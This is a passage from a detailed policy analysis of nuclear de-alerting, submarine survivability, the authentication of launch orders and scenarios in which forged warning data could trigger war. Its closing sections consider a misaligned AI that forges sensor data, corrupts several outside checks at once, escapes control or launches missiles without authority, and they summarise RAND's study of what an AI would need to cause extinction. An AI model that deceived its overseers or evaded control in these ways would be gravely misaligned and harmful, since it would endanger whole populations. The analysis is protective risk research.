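The last column shows Podvig's results multiplied by the number of warheads each missile carried. Fewer Russian missiles survive in both smaller forces because the cut also leaves the United States fewer targets to attack. The United States would need 204 of its 500 warheads to attack the silo-based force's 80 silos, seven garrisons and six patrols. That would leave 296, more than the 200 to 250 Podvig allowed for command posts, submarine ports and bomber bases. Russian commanders would therefore have as much reason as before to launch on warning. American commanders would have less reason to, since 192 submarine missiles would survive a Russian strike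 in every case.

Podvig warned that these averages are meant for comparing forces and don't prove that a disarming strike would work. The results depend heavily on the assumption about patrols. If the attacker failed to find one group, three more missiles would survive, and destroying a fully dispersed division by saturating its deployment area would take about 2,000 warheads. Podvig also left out forces that would be harder to destroy, such as one with more submarines at sea, because he thought the Russian military would reject them. The calculation is therefore good evidence against leaving 500 warheads on alert and relying on the smaller number to remove the pressure to launch, but not against Podvig's recommendation to take all of them off alert.

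### Should the other side be able to see?

Podvig wanted each country to keep its whole force off alert most of the time without revealing when. A missile that is not ready cannot launch by accident, whether or not a rival knows its status. Both countries would regularly practise restoring readiness, so neither could be sure of catching the other unprepared. Neither would see the other's readiness change during a crisis, so nothing would set off a race to restore it.

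Supporters of transparency want to reduce the rival's fear as well as the risk of an accident. If Russia cannot see that American missiles are off alert, it has to assume they are ready, so it still has reason to launch on warning. Blair argues that visible American restraint could persuade Russia to relax. Podvig's plan also requires a way to restore missiles covertly, and he concedes that designing one might take knowledge that is not public. Safing would be a poor choice if satellites could see maintenance crews driving to hundreds of silos.

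Warner testified that verification was essential, but that the measures a rival could verify, such as removing warheads, would be highly destabilising in a crisis. *Reframing Nuclear De-Alert* reports that participants in a 2009 expert seminar concluded that too much attention to verifying technical measures had given opponents of de-alerting an easy argument.

Secrecy has an advantage against forged intelligence. If a rival often returns its missiles to alert for practice, a report that it is doing so again is not very alarming. Under a transparent arrangement the same report would be shocking, but officers could check it using inspectors and monitoring equipment. Secrecy therefore seems better suited to measures that crews can reverse in hours, which leave little time to check a report, and openness to warheads in depots, where a rival could gain much more by cheating.

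### A forged re-alerting, hour by hour

In a hypothetical case, countries A and B each have 450 single-warhead missiles in safed silos and 90 maintenance teams working at the speed Blair assumed. Their submarines are at sea but also need hours to prepare a launch. A third party feeds A forged satellite images and intercepted orders indicating that crews are entering B's silos.

| Hour | Event | A's silo missiles ready | B's silo missiles ready |
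|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A believes the forgery and sends out its own crews | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | A's teams finish their first silos | 90 | 0 |
| 3 | B detects A's crews and sends out its own | 90 | 0 |
| 4.2 | A's satellites detect real crews at B's silos | 180 | 0 |
| 5.5 | B's teams finish their first silos | 180 | 90 |
| 9.1 | A finishes | 450 | 270 |
| 12.1 | B finishes | 450 | 450 |

The first result is a higher alert, not a launch. For the first three hours, A can discover the deception by asking to visit a few of B's silos or by comparing photographs from a source outside its own network. After that, the same checks would seem to confirm the forged data, because B's crews really are at work by then.

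Striking early would gain A little. At hour 9.1, with all its silo missiles ready, A could target only half of B's silos with two warheads each, and doing so would use up those missiles. The danger would be much greater if B had stored all its warheads in ten depots. Then 20 of A's missiles might be enough to destroy the depots, and A would have that many ready within 2.5 hours.

If neither country strikes, by hour 12 both can launch on warning during a crisis. A false warning of a missile attack that would have been harmless that morning could now lead to a launch within minutes. De-alerting has forced the adversary to carry out two deceptions instead of one and to sustain the first for several hours. That is a substantial obstacle, though an intruder who can forge satellite images of silos may also have access to missile warning data.

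Either government could still stop the sequence. Government A could require confirmation from outside its military networks before sending any crews, or decide that its submarines make a response unnecessary. Government B could invite observers to its silos before sending its own crews. Even at hour 12 both could stand down, since nothing irreversible has happened. If the warheads were in storage, the same sequence would take days or weeks, which would leave more time for diplomacy but also for new forgeries.

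### Hiding a real restoration

Suppose B really is restoring its missiles to alert and has corrupted the images and door sensors that A relies on. A stays off alert and cannot fire its silo missiles before B's warheads arrive. How much this matters depends on A's other nuclear forces. Kristensen and McKinzie's estimate of 37 to 88 surviving warheads is for this kind of surprise attack, and it does not count any submarines safely at sea.

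Inspectors are a valuable check because an intruder in a computer network cannot change what they see inside a silo. If they open 45 of B's 450 silos at random, their chance of finding at least one of *k* secretly restored missiles is about

1 − 0.9^*k*.

That is 41 per cent for five missiles, 88 per cent for 20 and more than 99 per cent for 50. Random visits are therefore likely to detect preparations large enough to threaten hundreds of silos, but much less likely to detect the handful of missiles that could destroy a few depots. B could also delay the visits, but the delay would itself be a warning.

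Blair therefore attaches strict conditions to moving all warheads into depots. Monitors would have to account for every warhead. Britain, France, China and perhaps other nuclear states would have to take part, because even a small arsenal could threaten the depots. He also wants strong storage sites, limits on conventional forces that could attack them, and an agreed procedure for any state that decides to re-alert.

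### De-alerting in 2026

Governments that reject de-alerting for silo missiles have accepted it for other weapons. The United States took its bombers off alert in September 1991, and the Soviet Union soon did the same. Kristensen and McKinzie report that Britain has kept its patrolling submarine at several days' notice to fire since 1998. NATO lengthened the preparation time for its nuclear-capable aircraft in Europe from minutes to weeks in 1995, and then to months in 2002. None of these changes led to a re-alerting race. But most came while relations with Moscow were improving, so they are weak evidence about how de-alerted forces would behave in a severe crisis.

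China, India and Pakistan still appear to store most of their warheads apart from their missiles, but China's loaded silos and India's occasionally armed submarine suggest a move towards higher readiness. Such changes make the weapons quicker to use, which leaves less time to discover a false alarm.

The treaty system that might have supported verified de-alerting has also broken down. Karas expected the inspection visits allowed under an earlier arms treaty to be extended so that inspectors could confirm the removal of warheads. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. Before it did, Vladimir Putin offered to observe its numerical limits for another year if the United States did too. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) quotes his foreign minister as saying that Washington needed only to announce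 its agreement, without negotiations. Donald Trump declined and called for talks that would include China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026).

Putin's offer covered the number of weapons but not their readiness. In 2015 a Global Zero commission led by Cartwright proposed that the two countries gradually stand down their alert forces, but neither did so. Woolf (2026), in *Four options for arms control after New START*, suggests high-level talks with Moscow and Beijing while the United States continues to update its arsenal. The three-way dialogue announced in Shenzhen could also cover alert levels.

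For now, the practical measures are those a government can adopt alone, without a treaty, such as safing its silos or secretly taking its missiles off alert, as Podvig proposed. Either would protect a country from its own false alarms, but neither would give a rival much proof that the missiles were off alert.

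## Do survivable forces remove the need for warning?

A state with submarines safely at sea can ignore a missile warning and still retaliate later if the attack proves real. Truck-mounted missiles and bombers depend more on warning, because their crews have to leave base before the warheads arrive. All these forces also need other information, above all a genuine order, and the leader who would give it may already be dead.

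### How each force survives

*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) compares two ways that missile submarines survive. American submarines patrol alone across tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, so an enemy would struggle even to begin a search. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect and would have to pass American allies to reach open water. They mostly stay in "bastions", areas near home where their navies, aircraft and mines threaten anyone searching for them.

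Bastions have a drawback in a conventional war. An American submarine hunting China's attack submarines might come close to a Chinese missile submarine by accident, and Beijing could mistake this for the start of a disarming strike.

Missiles on trucks survive by moving, so a sighting is soon out of date. Suppose a truck travels at 40 kilometres an hour and a warhead takes 30 minutes to arrive. Even if the attacker knows the truck's position at launch, the truck could drive 20 kilometres in either direction before impact, which leaves 40 kilometres of road to cover. Podvig assumed that this would take five or six warheads. If the sighting is already an hour old at launch, the stretch grows to 120 kilometres and the attacker needs about three times as many. Faster analysis of satellite images can remove that hour but not the flight time.

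Bombers survive by taking off on an alarm, and their crews can turn back if it is false.

Orders to submarines are harder to protect than the submarines, because seawater absorbs radio waves. A signal at 10 megahertz loses about 63 per cent of its strength in eight centimetres of seawater. At 20 kilohertz, the same loss takes about 1.8 metres. Navies therefore use very low frequencies, which carry little data and need enormous transmitters. An attacker can target a transmitter on land as easily as a silo, so a state also needs backups such as aircraft that trail long aerials.

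### The chance of losing every submarine

If an attacker destroys each of *n* submarines with probability *q*, and the losses are independent, the chance of losing them all is *q*ⁿ. For four submarines and *q* = 0.05, that is about six in a million. Now suppose there is also a probability *c* that one breakthrough exposes the whole fleet. The chance becomes

*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ⁿ.

With *c* = 0.02, the risk is about 2 per cent, or 3,200 times higher. As with sensors, a common cause of failure outweighs the benefit of redundancy. All the numbers in this table are invented.

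| Force | No shared breakthrough | 2% chance of a shared breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| One submarine at sea | 5% | 6.9% |
| Four submarines at sea | 0.0006% | 2% |
| Eight submarines at sea | Almost zero | 2% |
| Four submarines, plus mobile missiles with a separate 10% chance of total loss | 0.00006% | 0.2% |

Doubling the fleet from four submarines to eight does not reduce the shared risk, but adding mobile missiles cuts it to a tenth, provided the breakthrough doesn't expose the missiles too. Communications can matter more than the size of the fleet or the mix of forces. If the surviving submarines had a 10 per cent chance of never receiving a valid order, the chance of no retaliation would be about 12 per cent.

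The 2 per cent also describes only the defender's uncertainty about whether a breakthrough exists, since the attacker would know whether it had one. An attacker without a breakthrough should expect retaliation, and an attacker with one would still have to decide whether to trust a system it had never used in a nuclear war.

### Has AI made submarines easy to find?

The best recent evidence suggests that new detection technology has not made missile submarines vulnerable. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. Only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens for a submarine without emitting sound, improved detection, and the improvement was gradual. Sanchez considers a serious threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

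Stefanick reaches a similar conclusion for the next 20 years. A more sensitive detector finds more submarines but also raises more false alarms, and algorithms cannot fully compensate for quieter submarines in a noisy ocean. The range at which passive sonar can detect submarines seems to be shrinking. Nuclear submarines are so hard to hear that they have occasionally collided.

David Stupples, an electronic warfare specialist at City St George's, University of London, disagrees. He argues that the ocean is becoming transparent to machines, and that swarms of drone vessels could gather faint signals for AI to combine. Graham and Singer, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe a Chinese network of five sensor layers, from the seabed to space. Chinese and Russian forces shared tracking data in real time during an exercise near Vladivostok in August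 2025. DW also reports on a new Chinese AI system for detecting submarines, though Western experts doubt that it poses an immediate threat.

The Chinese network seems more dangerous to American attack submarines in the western Pacific than to missile submarines. A Trident missile has a range of about 12,000 kilometres, so the submarine carrying it can stay far outside the network. By Stefanick's reasoning, sensors near China's coast may mainly help China protect its own missile submarines. Sensors are much easier to install and maintain there than across a distant ocean.

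Forecasts about AI decades ahead deserve some suspicion, but this one depends less than most on how capable the software becomes. If a submarine's sound has faded into the background noise before it reaches a sensor, better analysis cannot recover it, so a new type of sensor would worry the sceptics more than a better algorithm would.

Finding one submarine is also far easier than destroying a whole force at once. James Fearon, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that even AI far beyond human ability could not make an attacker confident of success. Thousands of things would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the attack realistically. If a strike had 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9 per cent of the time, the whole strike would succeed only 37 per cent of the time. Fearon accepts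 that AI could make a first strike somewhat more effective, and expects the threatened state to respond with costly and possibly dangerous changes to its forces.

### Trucks, decoys and false confidence

Sanchez and Stefanick studied submarines, so their findings don't carry over to missiles on trucks, which are probably easier to find because satellites can photograph them and they usually stay near roads. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) describe a US research project from the late 1980s that was meant to use AI to turn reconnaissance of Soviet mobile missiles into targeting plans for bombers.

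Geist and Lohn also report on three workshops in 2017, where specialists disagreed about whether AI could track an enemy's retaliatory forces. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, thought it could. Another included an expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one program learns to make fakes that another cannot recognise. This group thought a state could use similar methods to hide its launchers, because most machine-learning systems are vulnerable to deception.

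Deception could work by adding decoys to the attacker's target list. Suppose a country has 100 real launchers and 1,000 decoys, and the attacker's software recognises 95 per cent of the real ones. If it also mistakes 2 per cent of the decoys for launchers, the list has 115 targets. If AI helps the country build better decoys and the software mistakes half of them for launchers, the list grows to 595. The attacker then needs about five times as many warheads and still misses five launchers.

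Jamming and false sounds can serve the same purpose at sea. Stefanick expects new technology to help the hider more than the seeker, partly because a state can first use it near home. Fearon adds that commanders can choose movements at random, and no AI can predict those movements without information about the choice.

This reply is persuasive about whether a first strike would succeed, but less so about whether someone might try one. Decoys protect a country when they leave an attacker unsure whether it has found every launcher, but they could encourage a strike if they fool the attacker into thinking it has. A third party that wanted a war could try to create the same false confidence by tampering with the attacker's data.

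### Britain can wait

Britain relies entirely on submarines for its own nuclear force and does not plan around firing before incoming weapons hit. It has four missile submarines and has patrolled continuously since April 1969, according to the UK government's *The UK's nuclear deterrent* (2026).

*United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019) gives the fullest public account of how Britain controls its nuclear missiles. Gower, a retired rear admiral who once oversaw nuclear policy at the defence ministry, used only public information. The missiles have had no targets loaded since 1994 and normally need several days' notice to fire, so a prime minister could not launch them within minutes of an alarm.

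In a crisis, the prime minister can secretly shorten the notice and send the submarine targeting information. The submarine is already at sea, so a rival sees no trucks at silos and no submarine leaving port. This largely avoids the re-alerting race that critics fear with de-alerted silo missiles.

Britain normally has only one submarine on patrol, so the reassuring calculation for four does not apply. An attacker would have to find only that one at sea and could target the others in port. *Britain's Nuclear Question* (Watkins and Panda, 2026) discusses how an ageing fleet is straining continuous patrols. Replacements are due to enter service in the 2030s.

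Robert Forsyth, a former Polaris submarine officer, raised another objection in a comment on Gower's essay, arguing that a force at several days' notice is poorly placed to respond to a surprise attack. This would be a serious problem for missiles in silos, which the attack might destroy before they could be launched. An undetected submarine could still retaliate after the delay, provided that its crew could still obtain an order.

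### How does a crew know that an order is genuine?

The prime minister would send a firing order from one of several secure sites, the main one deep beneath the defence ministry in London. Gower explains that two authorised operators handle the message at every stage. They send it by several routes, at least one of which could survive a devastating attack on Britain. On the submarine, two officers, neither of them the captain, check the message against two separate sets of codes.

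The crew does not reply, because a transmission could reveal its position, so it cannot ask whether the prime minister is certain. British missiles also have no permissive action links, the locks that require an outside code before a weapon will work. Such locks would prevent the crew from retaliating if the government were destroyed. Without them, Britain depends on its procedures and officers to prevent an unauthorised launch.

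Fearon suggests combining encryption with random codes on paper, known only to the sender and receiver. These codes make it hard to forge an order. They do not depend on a mathematical problem that a computer might solve, so weaknesses like those Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 would not help an intruder guess them. Someone could still steal or copy the paper.

Authentication shows who sent an order but not whether the reason for it was true. If false data persuaded the prime minister to retaliate, the order would still pass every check on the submarine. Forsyth recalled that he and his fellow commander had agreed not to fire without positive signs that Britain was under attack. In a reply, Gower called this insubordination and said it had left a gap in Britain's deterrent.

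Forsyth's private rule would have offered some protection against an order from a deceived prime minister. But it would also have let an attacker prevent retaliation by making conditions at home seem normal. A silent submarine has few ways to investigate, so its officers are badly placed to overrule a genuine order. It makes more sense to require better evidence before the prime minister sends the order.

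Submarines are also a poor fit for Winnefeld's proposal to order retaliation immediately and cancel it later if the warning proves false. Gower writes that a cancellation might not reach the crew in time. British advisers would tell a prime minister who doubted the warning to withhold the order until the last safe moment. A long delay between the order and the launch would make the cancellation more likely to arrive in time, but would not guarantee it.

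### The letters of last resort

Britain prepares differently for an attack that kills the leader before an order goes out. Each new prime minister writes a sealed letter to the captain of every missile submarine, saying what to do if the government no longer exists. *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* reported that Andy Burnham had to write a new set after becoming prime minister on July 20, 2026. In a crisis, the prime minister can also name deputies with authority to order a launch, so the letters apply only if those deputies are gone too.

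Arms Control Wonk's *MAD nukes and Englishmen* (2007) quotes the historian Peter Hennessy on the four instructions a letter might contain:

- Put the submarine under American command.
- Sail to Australia.
- Retaliate.
- Use the captain's own judgement.

This list comes from an unnamed nuclear planner, not an official document. The Cabinet Office has confirmed that it holds information about the options but refuses to release it, according to Pashby's *Cabinet Office declines to share information it holds about PM's nuke orders* (2026).

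An attacker cannot know what the prime minister's letters say, so it cannot count on escaping retaliation by killing the prime minister. The letters thus provide some of the protection against decapitation that American officials have sought from launch on warning, but they don't require anyone to act on a radar report.

The captain must instead infer from silence that the government is gone. In Hennessy's account, the crew searches for broadcasts, and one of the last tests is whether the *Today* programme on BBC Radio 4 has been silent for several days. Gower says only that the process is exhaustive and takes a considerable time. The rule for the older Polaris submarines apparently allowed a much quicker decision. Wikipedia's article *Letters of last resort* cites a 1983 Cabinet Office brief with instructions for captains to open the letter after an evident nuclear attack or four hours without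 naval communications.

A radio station can go silent for reasons other than an attack. Forces News repeats a report that submarines briefly went on nuclear alert in 2004, when Radio 4 was off the air for 15 minutes. The story is hard to reconcile with a test that lasts several days, and no official account confirms it. If true, it shows that a broadcasting fault can raise a crew's readiness even when it cannot cause a launch.

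Several days of silence would be much harder for a deceiver to arrange. Interfering with the navy's transmitters would not silence foreign radio stations, many of which would report Britain's destruction if it had happened and carry on as normal if it had not. More worryingly, an attacker who had destroyed the government could keep a fake Radio 4 on air. AI can imitate presenters' voices, but the attacker would also need a working transmitter and would have to keep other stations from contradicting it. A crew that listened to many countries' broadcasts would be difficult to fool into believing either that Britain had been destroyed when it had not, or that it had survived when it had not.

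### Perimeter acts on silence too

Perimeter, the Soviet backup command system, is also meant for a situation in which the leader is dead, but it is designed to act much faster. Geist and Lohn write that the Soviet Union reportedly considered a fully automatic version, nicknamed "Dead Hand", but seems to have rejected it. The system it chose would pass launch authority to lower-ranking officers, so a person would still have to act.

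Such a system can reduce the pressure to launch on warning. A leader who trusts it can wait to see whether missiles land, because retaliation no longer depends on the leader's survival. This is an advantage over a posture that gives a president who doubts the warning only minutes to decide.

But false data could still affect Perimeter through the three conditions that Yarynich described. A false missile alarm might persuade leaders to give the preliminary authorisation. An ordinary failure, or an intruder, might then cut communications. Faking the nuclear explosions would be much harder, but one real explosion, perhaps from a terrorist bomb, might meet the last condition. The crew would then have to judge the evidence in a bunker, cut off from the people best able to explain it.

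A British submarine captain can spend days listening for signs of life. The public does not know how long a Perimeter crew would wait, and a short wait would make the human check much weaker. Perimeter reportedly uses AI, but this is unconfirmed and the AI's role is unclear. Software that only sorts seismic signals would be less worrying than software that decides whether all three conditions hold.

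### Automatic threats

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) cites two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who have argued that the United States needs its own dead hand to deter an attack on Washington. Schwartz and Horowitz are more concerned that a state could use automation to support aggression.

Researchers tested this idea with British members of parliament and the general public. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia and threatens nuclear attacks on NATO countries that come to its aid. Participants found the threat more credible and were more willing to back down when Russia had automated it, because a human leader might hesitate to start a war that would destroy their own country, while a machine would carry out the threat regardless.

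The experiment measured reactions to an imaginary crisis, so it is weak evidence of how a government would behave in a real one. It is better evidence of why a leader might be tempted to automate a threat. Automation makes the threat believable, but it also makes corrupted data more dangerous, because no person can stop the launch when the machine is wrong.

The risk of a mistaken launch also depends on the trigger. A system built to retaliate for a nuclear attack can wait for explosions, which are very hard to fake. One built to keep NATO out of Estonia would need to detect an intervention from reports of troops, aircraft or missile strikes. An adversary could fake those reports more easily, and battlefield confusion could make them wrong even without deception. A government could require a person to approve the launch, but that would weaken the promise that nobody could stop it.

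### If a state wrongly believes its submarines have been found

Leaders who trust their submarines to survive an attack need much stronger evidence before launching on warning. They could lose that trust even if the submarines remained safe. If forged intelligence convinced them that an enemy was tracking every submarine, their silo missiles would seem much more important, and they might put those missiles back on alert and prepare to fire them before impact. A false missile alarm would then be far more dangerous.

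Geist and Lohn warned in 2018 that a tracking system is destabilising even if it merely seems capable. They pointed to Russia, where fears for its mobile missiles seemed to have encouraged new investment in large silo missiles, which would probably have to be launched during an attack to survive. Russia's interest in launch on warning is much older than those fears, so they cannot be the whole explanation. But the case suggests that a state may change its forces because of what it thinks an enemy can do.

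Forged evidence of this kind would be difficult to disprove quickly. Suppose a country's intelligence agency obtains what looks like an enemy's record of where that country's submarines have been. Headquarters may not know exactly where a submarine keeping radio silence has been, so it could check the record against the submarine's own log only after the patrol ended. Even an accurate record would not prove that the enemy had found a way to track submarines underwater, because an intruder might have stolen an old patrol plan and based the record on it.

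A government could prepare for this by keeping detailed patrol plans off its networks and having captains choose some of their movements at random. If stolen tracks also matched the random movements, the government would have good reason to suspect real tracking or a leak from the submarine. It could also decide in peacetime what evidence would justify changing its posture, and ask scientists outside the warning and intelligence agencies to judge any supposed breakthrough. Those checks might take weeks, which is a good reason to begin them before a crisis.

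## Which combinations hold when several data streams are false at once?

De-alerted silos and submarines that can wait both hold up well against a false report of an attack, even one that appears on every military screen. A force ready to launch on warning does not, because its leader has to decide before the lack of explosions would show that the report was false. The ranking changes when false data hide a real attack or when a real bomb comes from an unknown source.

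### Two hundred missiles that do not exist

In this invented scenario, two nuclear-armed states have been close to war for a week. At minute 0, one state's satellites report 200 missiles rising from its rival's territory, carrying enough warheads to destroy most of the first state's silos. Radar then shows matching tracks. Intelligence reports from the past two days describe preparations for a strike, and the hotline is dead. The rival has launched nothing. A single intruder has forged the satellite and radar data, planted the intelligence reports and cut the hotline.

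The intruder controls every military warning network, including the screens at the radar sites, but nothing outside them, so civilian seismographs, ordinary telephones and foreign broadcasters still work. Asking whether the attack makes sense, as Petrov did in 1983, no longer helps, because 200 missiles is a believable first strike.

The timings below assume a thirty-minute flight, seven minutes from the leader's order until the missiles are at high altitude, and Blair's estimate for restoring safed silos.

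| Minute | Ready to launch on warning | Waits for detonations | De-alerted silos | Submarines under ride-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Both kinds of sensor report an attack | The same | The same | The same |
| 15 | The leader hears the launch options | The leader starts preparing retaliation | The leader learns that no missile can leave for hours | The leader learns that the submarines can wait |
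| 23 | Last chance to order a launch before impact | Forces are ready, with some locks removed | Maintenance crews are getting ready to leave | The leader is on the way to a protected site |
| 30 | The state's missiles are at high altitude | No explosions, so no launch | No explosions, and no crew has reached a silo | No explosions |
| 35 | Staff realise the attack was false | The leader can cancel the preparations | The crews can turn back | The leader can stand the forces down |
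| About 55 | The missiles land on the rival | Nothing lands | Nothing lands | Nothing lands |

The deception can defeat the launch-on-warning force by minute 23. The absence of explosions would be the best evidence against it, but that comes seven minutes too late. Before then, only a source outside the military networks, such as an ally with its own radar, could show that the screens were wrong, and somebody would have had to arrange that call in advance. The leader can still refuse to launch, but everything in the briefing supports launching, including the agreement between satellites and radar, which is weak evidence when one intruder can reach both.

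By minute 35 the staff know that every target is intact. Their own missiles have about twenty minutes left to fly, and nobody can recall them. The rival's sensors now correctly show an attack, and if the rival is also ready to launch on warning, it may fire back before the first warhead lands. With the hotline dead, the first leader would have to explain the mistake over an ordinary telephone line or on television.

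A force that waits for detonations gets past minute 23 without firing. To keep up the deception, the intruder would also have to fake explosions, which they might manage for a minute or two through the military detectors. The quickest check is to telephone the missile bases, because the screens must be wrong if a crew answers from a base they show as destroyed.

At the de-alerted silos, the intruder can fully convince the leader that an attack is under way and still not cause a launch, because the first missiles would not be ready until about two hours and 45 minutes after the alarm. This result assumes the state's submarines also need hours to prepare.

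The submarine force has the least reason to react, since its missiles will be just as usable the next day. The leader may move to safety and send bombers into the air, and the rival may notice both.

Exposing the deception might not calm anyone. The leader would know that somebody had entered the warning system during a crisis, and the obvious suspect would be the rival, who might want to blind the system before a real attack. A frightened government could let the maintenance crews continue to the silos, which might start a re-alerting race. Officers who had seen 200 reported missiles turn out to be false would also be slower to believe the next alarm. That would be a serious problem for a state that relies on warning, but a minor one for a state that plans to ride out an attack.

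### The hidden attack and the unclaimed bomb

In the reverse deception, two hundred real missiles are in flight, but the satellites, radars and intelligence reports show no attack. Under every posture, the leader learns of the attack at minute 30, when the first warheads explode.

The launch-on-warning force loses the silo missiles that its posture is meant to save. The force that waits for detonations has a similar problem, because it plans to prepare during the warning period. Some of its missiles may survive the first explosions, but the leader would have to start the whole procedure while more warheads were landing.

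The de-alerted silos are also lost, but they would have been lost even with a perfect warning, because their missiles could not have launched within thirty minutes. Because the attack is hidden, the state loses the chance to move its leaders and bombers. Its submarines at sea survive, and it can retaliate if someone with the authority to give the order is alive and can reach them.

Finally, suppose that during the same crisis a nuclear bomb on a cargo ship destroys a port, and forged satellite data show one missile leaving the rival's territory half an hour before the explosion. A sensible leader would not have launched in response to a single missile before it landed. After the explosion, that leader can launch hundreds of missiles from the launch-on-warning force within minutes.

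An unclaimed bomb is most dangerous to a force that waits for detonations before launching, because a single explosion meets the condition for launch unless planners have required explosions at several sites. De-alerting guarantees a delay of a few hours, but only riding out the attack leaves enough time to identify who set off the bomb.

### Postures against corruptions

The table extends the comparison to the other kinds of corrupted information. Each column shows one posture on its own, although in practice states combine them.

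| Corruption | Launch on warning | Launch after first detonations | De-alerted silos | Submarines under ride-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False attack | Fails: the decision comes before the missing explosions | Mostly holds: the intruder must also fake explosions | Holds: no missile is ready for hours | Holds: waiting costs the submarines nothing |
| Hidden attack | Fails: without an alarm, the silos are lost | Partly holds: explosions reveal the attack, but nobody has prepared | Fails, but good warning would not have saved the silos either | Holds if orders can still reach the submarines |
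| False enemy readiness | Weak: leaders become readier to believe the next alarm | Weak: leaders may prepare to launch too early | Weak: it can start a re-alerting race | Mostly holds: there is little to gain by hurrying |
| False own-force status | Fails: fear of losing missiles or communications adds pressure to fire | Weak: a dead line can look like a destroyed base | Mostly holds: crews can inspect the silos | Weak: a false claim that the submarines have been found is slow to disprove |
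| Forged or blocked order | Weak: a forged order could take effect within minutes | Weak: preparation may already have removed some locks | Holds against forgery: a safed missile ignores signals | Weak against blocking: a silent crew cannot ask what happened |
| False culprit | Weak: missiles are ready for hasty revenge | Fails: one real explosion can satisfy the rule | Partly holds: the delay is shorter than an investigation | Mostly holds: leaders can wait for evidence, though some may be forged |

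No combination holds in every case. Launch on warning does worst, and submarines under a ride-out policy do best. The submarines are mainly vulnerable to blocked orders and to false reports that an enemy is tracking them, which are problems of communications and intelligence rather than missile warning.

### Which safeguards cover each other's gaps?

Adding sensors to a launch-on-warning force means an intruder has to forge more data, but the deadline stays at minute 23. A promise not to launch on warning is more useful, but if the silos stay ready to launch, a leader who believes 200 missiles are on their way has to keep that promise under pressure for about eight minutes.

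Pairing de-alerted silos with submarines that are slow to fire works much better. Safing prevents a deceived leader from firing the silo missiles, and the submarines can still retaliate if an attacker destroys the silos. The submarines should need hours or days to fire, as Britain's normally do, or the leader could fire them instead during a false alarm. A rule against immediate retaliation for a single explosion, together with officers practised in using sources outside the military networks, would address much of the remaining risk.

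This combination requires the state to give up the option of destroying enemy missiles before they launch and to be willing to lose its silos. The state also needs several submarines at sea, deputies who can take over if the leader is killed, and communications that survive an attack.

Many nuclear states don't have all that. A country that depends on truck-mounted missiles can reasonably disperse them on an alarm instead, because a mistaken dispersal is reversible. It can then wait for explosions at several sites before launching. The plan is weakest against a hidden attack, which could catch the trucks in their garrisons. Keeping a few trucks on patrol at all times would reduce that danger, but it would also keep some weapons closer to use.

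### Which results depend on who the deceiver is?

Some of these results hold for any deceiver, because altering data cannot return a safed missile to launch readiness or destroy a city. Others depend on the deceiver having human limits, which a misaligned AI might not have.

States would rarely try to fake an attack, mainly because they fear retaliation, but that fear doesn't help the victim once the deception has begun. Fear matters more in a hidden attack, because surviving submarines deter only an attacker with something to lose. If an AI somehow launched one country's missiles without authority, retaliation would fall on that country's people, who might be as surprised as the victims. The submarines would still give the victim's leader time to discover this, but they would not have prevented the attack.

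How well outside checks work depends on how many of them an intruder can corrupt. In an invented example, a government has prepared five checks, and a human team has a one in five chance of corrupting each. If the attempts are independent, the team's chance of corrupting all five is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If copies of an AI could work on all five at once, with a four in five chance of corrupting each, the chance would be 0.8⁵, or about one in three.

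A leader who can wait needs less from these checks than one who must decide at once, because a single uncorrupted source is enough to justify waiting. In-person checks are especially valuable, since an AI may be able to imitate a familiar voice on the telephone but would need human help to be physically present at a silo.

AI inside the warning system makes it harder to judge how far corruption could reach. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) points out that weak oversight of a powerful AI could turn a vulnerability into a threat, because the AI might escape control. If the same model combined the sensor data, summarised the intelligence and searched for signs of tampering, a government could mistake its outputs for three independent assessments.

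A deceiver's ability to keep forging data for a long time affects the results less than one might expect. A false attack ends at minute 30, so being able to continue longer doesn't help, but false reports about enemy readiness or a bomb's origin can continue for weeks. During those weeks the deceiver must answer each new question from analysts without contradicting itself, which an AI could probably do better than a human team. A tireless deceiver is therefore most dangerous to a state that stores its warheads in depots and relies on a long re-alerting process for safety. But a long deception also gives inspectors more chances to open a supposedly restored silo and find the missile still off alert.

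### RAND's study of human extinction

In May 2025, RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examines what an AI would need in order to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project and worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for a counterexample. They examined whether an AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change, but not whether it would try.

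The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the study's three routes to nuclear use. A government might deliberately put AI into the decision chain, an AI might deceive people into using the weapons, or an AI might take control without authority, probably through computer networks when nuclear safeguards were weak. RAND distinguishes "soft" deception, such as messages that persuade leaders a strike is necessary, from "hard" deception, which manipulates technical data or signals. The scenario of 200 false missiles combines the two.

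RAND found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Vermeer argues that some people would probably survive even if all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads were used, because people are too numerous and dispersed to all be killed directly, there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. The team could not rule out engineered pathogens as an extinction threat. It also judged that mass-producing powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, though it was unclear how AI would bring this about.

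According to the study, an AI would need four things to succeed: the objective of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to hide its actions and persuade people to help, and the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

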